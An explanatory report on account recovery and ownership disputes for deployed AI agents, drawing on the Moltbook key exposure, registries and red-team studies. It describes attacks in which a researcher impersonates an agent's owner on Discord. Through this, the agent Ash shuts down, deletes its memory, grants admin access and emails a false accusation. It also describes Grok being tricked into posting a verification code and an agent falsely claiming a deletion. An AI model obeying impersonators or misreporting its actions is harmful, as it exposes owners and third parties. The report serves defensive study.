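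The Drift incident is good evidence for revoking keys widely and restoring access in stages. It is not evidence for cleaning an agent's memory, because the published accounts describe an intruder who used Drift's tokens directly rather than steering its conversations. Nobody disputed that Salesloft owned Drift, so the company did not need a waiting period to prove it.

### When an intruder has the owner's account

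OpenAI advises the owner of a hacked account to change the password through an emailed link, which ends all current sessions within 30 minutes. That gives a person little time to read someone else's chats, but an agent that acts every five seconds could take 360 more actions. The emailed link doesn't help if the intruder has changed the account's email address or controls the mailbox.

API keys usually work without a password, so the owner should replace them separately. OpenAI asks customers to contact support immediately if they think someone has stolen a key. It also has a web form for reporting unauthorised activity, and may refund charges once it validates the claim and the customer secures the account, according to OpenAI's *Unrecognized ChatGPT or API Credit Purchase Charges*.

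Getting an answer can take much longer. In *Account Compromised & No Support Response for 10 Days*, a business customer complains that intruders used up its API credits and that OpenAI then restricted its account. After ten days it had received no meaningful reply and was struggling to serve its own customers. This is a single case, described only by the customer.

Anthropic does not appear to publish comparable instructions for a hijacked account. Neither company seems to have published a waiting period like Google's for claimants who can't sign in.

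A provider that introduced a waiting period before returning a hijacked agent to its owner should freeze the agent first, since freezing needs much less proof than a handover. Without a freeze, an agent acting every five seconds could take 34,560 actions for the intruder during a 48-hour wait. A partial freeze could still let the agent do harmless work, such as answering questions about opening hours.

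The provider would also have to decide what counts as an objection. If it copied Apple's activity rule, a hijacked agent could defeat its owner's claim simply by continuing to work. Only a person who signs in should be able to object, and an objection made through a sign-in method added since the suspected takeover should count for little. These are inferences from account recovery, and nobody appears to have tested them on agents.

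### Copies and unreliable reports

A mailbox stays with its provider, but an intruder who controls an agent may be able to copy its instructions and memory and run the copy elsewhere. Returning the original to its owner does not stop the copy. Revoking the agent's keys cuts the copy off from the owner's services, but the copy still has the memory, which may include customers' names and orders, and could go on writing to those customers in the company's style. The owner may have to tell customers which address is genuine.

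The hijacked agent may also have passed malicious instructions to other agents. The summary of the six agencies' guidance mentions this risk in systems where several agents work together. An owner with ten connected agents should therefore check the other nine before restarting the one that caused the alarm.

Asking the agent whether it has recovered is a poor test, because the malicious instructions may shape its answer. An owner should check the agent's stored memory instead, as Chen and colleagues did when an agent claimed to have deleted something.

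This also limits what automatic repair can offer. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which an agent checks after each step whether it has caused harm, such as copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, it repairs the damage, ends the task and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. In tests on three types of agent, the success rates for detection, repair and prevention all exceeded 90 percent. But the agent itself does the checking and repairs, so the results are encouraging for mistakes by an agent that is otherwise working properly, but much less so for an agent that is following an outsider's instructions.

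Developers can also try to train a model to stop helping an intruder. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, covers cases where Claude's legitimate chain of authority is compromised. That chain is normally Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and their users. If Claude has strong evidence of a compromise, such as theft of the model, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down.

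Becoming passive resembles a freeze, since it denies the intruder help without making Claude choose a new owner. But an intruder who signs in with a small company's stolen password looks just like the owner, so Claude may have no strong evidence that anything is wrong. Training also may not reliably produce the behavior Anthropic wants. An owner still needs a way to stop the agent without the model's cooperation, such as a switch at the provider or the power to revoke the agent's keys at each service.

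## False claims to own a deployed AI agent

A provider can return a hijacked agent only if it knows who the owner is. Whoever can sign in to a mailbox normally controls the whole account, but an agent has several parts, and different people may control them.

### Five things an owner might have

Suppose a small hotel hires a freelance developer to build an agent that takes bookings.

| What someone may have | What it lets them do | Who has it in the example |
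| --- | --- | --- |
| The account with the AI company | Change or cancel the model service | The developer |
| A secret key | Act as the agent at the service that issued the key | The developer and the hotel's bookkeeper |
| The machine the agent runs on | Stop the agent, and read or change its memory | The developer, who rents it from a hosting company |
| The public name or registry entry | Decide which agent customers reach | The hotel's manager |
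| A contract | Ask a court to order a handover | The hotel |

If the hotel and the developer disagree over who owns the agent, each can claim it in good faith. The AI company's records list the developer. The contract may favour the hotel, but the AI company has never seen it. No earlier record shows an undisputed owner, so the AI company has no clear owner to return control to. Having a secret key is even weaker evidence of ownership, because people can copy it.

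A careful definition of "owner" doesn't solve the problem. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) defines the owner as the person who first configures the agent, has administrative control over where it runs, and can change or revoke its permissions. The developer fits that description today, but the contract may give the hotel the right to take over the agent.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, service address, software version, payment wallet, permitted tasks and past behaviour. A platform could use such a record to determine what it had to return, but somebody would have to update the record whenever one of these changed.

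An impostor can make a false claim of ownership either to the platform, which can change its records or issue new keys, or to the agent itself, which may obey anyone it takes for its owner.

### How Moltbook ties an agent to a person

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has an unusually simple claim procedure:

1. The agent registers and receives a secret key, a claim link and a verification code.
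2. The agent sends the claim link to its human.
3. The human posts the code on their own social media account.

Willison captured the site's home page that month, when the last step was "Tweet to verify ownership". The copy of Moltbook's instructions at Playbooks requires only this post, while the copy at LM Studio has the human verify an email address first, so that they can sign in and manage the account later. The email address also gives the platform a second way to verify the owner if they lose the social media account. According to its instructions on ClawHub, Moltter, a similar site, uses only an emailed link, so anyone who takes over the mailbox can probably pass as the owner.

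Some agents may have no recorded owner, since *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional. Moltbook also doesn't verify that an account belongs to an AI agent, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which studied the site until late March.

There are few documented cases of anyone falsely claiming an agent from a platform. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026) describes the clearest one, a demonstration by the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly. O'Reilly registered a Moltbook account called Grok-1 and tricked Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, into posting the verification code on X. Moltbook then treated the account as Grok's, although O'Reilly controlled it.

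Nobody lost an existing agent, but the trick exposed a flaw in the procedure. A public post shows only that an account published the text, and a chatbot may publish text for anyone who asks. Signing in to the social media account would be better evidence that the claimant controls it. Notifying xAI and waiting a day might also have stopped the claim, if someone there had read the notice.

### Moltbook's exposed keys

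Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by a security firm, describes a much larger failure. Moltbook's web pages contained a database key, and the site had not set the rules that should have limited what the key could do. Anyone who found it could read and change the whole database, which held:

- the secret keys of about 1.5 million agents, along with their claim tokens and verification codes
- about 35,000 email addresses
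- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included keys for other services

A stranger with an agent's secret key could post and send messages as that agent. Wiz also changed an existing post to prove it could. An attacker could have used the same access to plant malicious instructions for thousands of agents to read.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook protected the agents' keys by 23:29, blocked changes to posts by 00:44 and closed the last gap Wiz had found at 01:00. Wiz showed that anyone could have taken over any account, but did not report that a criminal had. O'Reilly told Field that an intruder might also reach an agent's functions outside Moltbook, such as checking in for a flight, but Field reports no case of this.

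Strangers might have copied the exposed keys before the database was closed, so Moltbook could no longer use a valid key to tell an owner from an intruder. BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication* advised owners to change their keys "if that feature becomes available", which suggests that they couldn't yet do it themselves.

Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied which agents came back, treating regular posting times as a sign that an agent was running on its own schedule and irregular times as a sign that a person was prompting it. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. About three quarters of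 the agents originally running on their own schedule did not reappear during the study.

Cancelling the keys was still the right decision, since a stranger might have had any of them. Some owners had probably lost interest in the new website. But owners who left their agents running unattended would have been the slowest to notice that they needed to reconnect them.

The exposed database also listed about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents. If a platform lets one person manage that many agents through a single sign-in, one mistaken handover could give an impostor all of them.

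### When someone tells the agent they are its owner

Shapira and colleagues tested this second kind of false claim in early 2026. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine, with access to email and the chat service Discord. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The study describes 16 cases, three of which involved someone posing as an agent's owner.

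In one case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to Chris, the name of an agent's owner. The agent, Ash, had already refused the researcher's requests in that channel. It noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the name Chris, and Ash accepted them as its owner. It complied with requests to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and instructions, and give the researcher administrative access. Several researchers had tried to pose as owners before one found this weakness.

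A researcher later used the same method to pose as Chris and tell Ash about an invented emergency. The researcher told Ash to warn all its contacts that a named person was dangerous. Ash emailed the accusation, and several recipients asked about it within minutes.

The remaining case closely resembles account recovery. A researcher emailed two other agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. The email said an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and asked the agents to ignore the "fake Andy" for now. Both agents refused. They checked by messaging Andy's Discord account and got a reply saying it was still Andy, but a hijacker would have given the same answer.

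The researcher then offered a photograph and answers to personal questions. The agents rejected both, and Doug objected that the claimant would be deciding what counted as proof. The refusal was correct, and it prevented a takeover like the one Ash's mistake had allowed. But Doug and Mira would presumably also have locked out a real owner whose accounts had been hijacked.

Three cases can't show how often agents make either mistake. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so the model, the channel or the story could explain the different results. Newer models may behave differently. Strangers don't always need to pose as the owner. In other cases, agents followed most instructions from strangers unless the instructions looked harmful, and one agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails.

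### Checking ownership outside the conversation

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions, so the agent can recognise the owner in any channel. This would have exposed the false Chris. The ID wouldn't help if an intruder had taken over the real owner's Discord account, and other services may not have a comparable ID.

OpenClaw checks whether a message comes from the owner, but *SudoBench* (2026), a study of how agents handle permissions, found that the program doesn't consistently tell the model who sent each message. The program uses the check only to decide whether to allow owner-only tools. OpenClaw's developers designed it as a personal assistant for one trusted person and closed a report about this behaviour without planning a change.

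As with help desk resets, a block in the software is safer than relying on the model to judge the sender, but it protects only the tools on the owner-only list. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents broad access, including the power to edit their own instructions, so an impostor who convinced an agent could change whom it would obey later. An agent should not have that power, and it could pass any ownership claim to the platform, which can check evidence the agent lacks.

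### Ownership registries

A public registry could record who owns an agent without relying on any one platform. The best-known example is ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) gives its launch date as 29 January 2026. In a draft of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, each agent gets a digital token, and whoever owns the token owns the agent and can transfer it.

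Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* explains that an agent's entry involves two keys. Whoever holds the owner's key can transfer the token, change the entry's description and web address, and choose the agent's wallet. The running agent signs its work with the wallet's own key. The consequences of losing a key therefore depend heavily on which one is lost.

| What happens | What the owner can do | What an intruder can do |
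| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner loses the wallet key | Authorise a new wallet | Nothing |
| An intruder copies the wallet key | Authorise a new wallet | Sign as the agent until then |
| The owner loses the owner's key | Register the agent again, without its past reviews | Nothing |
| An intruder copies the owner's key | Try to move the token first | Transfer the token or point the entry to another service |

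The draft lists no procedure for returning a token to someone who has lost the owner's key. The agent may go on working, but nobody can correct its entry or replace its wallet if an intruder later copies the wallet key. After a theft, the public record shows when the token moved. This may help the owner prove what happened, but it doesn't return the token. The transfer clears the agent's wallet, so the thief has to authorise a new one. The reviews stay with the token, so the thief also gets the agent's reputation.

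The thief does not get the running agent, which may still be working on the owner's machine while the registry sends new customers to the thief's copy.

Owners can prepare for this by keeping the token in a wallet with guardians and a time lock. The registry could also add its own recovery procedure, since RNWY says its contracts are upgradeable. But the registry would then face the same tradeoff between takeover and lockout as Apple and Google.

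The owner in the registry may not be the person who uses the agent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. An account linked to the platform Nookplot had received 6,975 tokens and passed on 6,909. Another platform, Olas, kept the tokens for 605 agents in a shared contract. If ownership of one of those agents were disputed, the registry would show only that Olas's contract held the token.

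Most entries do not lead to a working agent either. Only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed at least one service. *Web3 x AI Agents* points out that anyone can register, so an entry means little if it costs little to create. Someone could register the hotel's booking agent before the hotel did, so an earlier registration date would not prove ownership. A rival design, *ERC-8122* (Makeig, 2025), also gives each agent a single owner. Neither design resolves the hotel's dispute unless the two sides agree in advance to hold the token in a shared wallet.

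### Four disputes

The examples below are invented, but disputes like them are foreseeable. The suggested rules extend what works for accounts, and nobody appears to have tested them on agents.

| Dispute | Who may freeze the agent | Proof needed for a handover | Who gets a notice | Whether a wait helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An employee who built the agent has left | The employer | Control of the company's accounts, and evidence that the agent did company work | The former employee and the company's administrators | Yes, for a few days |
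| A contractor and a client both claim it | Either one, but only partly | A signed agreement or a court order | Both | No |
| The owner has died | A relative with a death certificate | Legal authority over the estate | The owner's own addresses and any named contacts | Yes, for several weeks |
| A thief has a valid key | Anyone with the key or an older sign-in method | Evidence from before the theft, other than the key | Every contact on file before the theft | Only before a handover |

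Account recovery usually favours whoever has the oldest evidence. That may be the wrong person when the employee who built an agent has left, because they still have the first password, the first device and the earliest bills. These show who used to run the agent, but not who should run it now.

The employer can usually revoke the agent's access to its mail and files without the AI company's help, which leaves time to decide what to do with the account. If the former employee built the agent in a personal account, handing over the whole account could expose private conversations. The AI company could instead give the former employee a few days to object, then copy the agent's instructions and work records to the employer's account. If the agent was in a business account from the start, an administrator can remove the employee.

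When a contractor and a client both claim to own an agent, both will object on the first day, and waiting another month won't help the provider determine which of them is right. The provider can keep the agent working but block transfers, bulk downloads and changes to the bank account that receives payments.

A full freeze would give the contractor too much power. If the agent takes $2,000 of bookings a day and the hotel owes the contractor $3,000, a two-day freeze could cost the hotel more than the debt. The hotel might pay even if it had good reason to withhold the money. The two sides could avoid most of this by naming the hotel as an administrator at the start and agreeing when the contractor's access ends.

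An agent may keep answering messages and making payments after its owner dies, whereas a mailbox mostly sits unused. By default, OpenClaw starts an agent every 30 minutes to check for work, according to Shapira and colleagues. Under an activity rule like Apple's, the agent's activity could block the family's claim.

A death certificate should be enough to partially freeze an agent, so that it makes no new commitments but still pays existing bills. Handing over the agent needs more proof, because a relative with a certificate may not be the heir. Waiting several weeks before the handover would protect a living owner from a forged certificate, even if the owner was travelling. The family may only want to shut the agent down, which would also avoid exposing the owner's private conversations to a new owner.

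A thief with a valid key is the case closest to observed incidents, since strangers could read Moltbook's keys and an intruder used tokens stolen from Drift. A key may also give access to more than one service. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that OpenClaw closely links its sign-in tokens to control over what the agent does, so a thief with such a token may be able to give the agent orders.

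Anyone who has the key should be able to cancel it immediately. A thief who did this would lose access, and the owner would lose only some working time. The provider should not send a replacement key to the person who cancelled the old one unless that person has other evidence of ownership from before the theft. If that evidence is weak, the provider can wait a day or two for objections, because the thief cannot use the cancelled key in the meantime.
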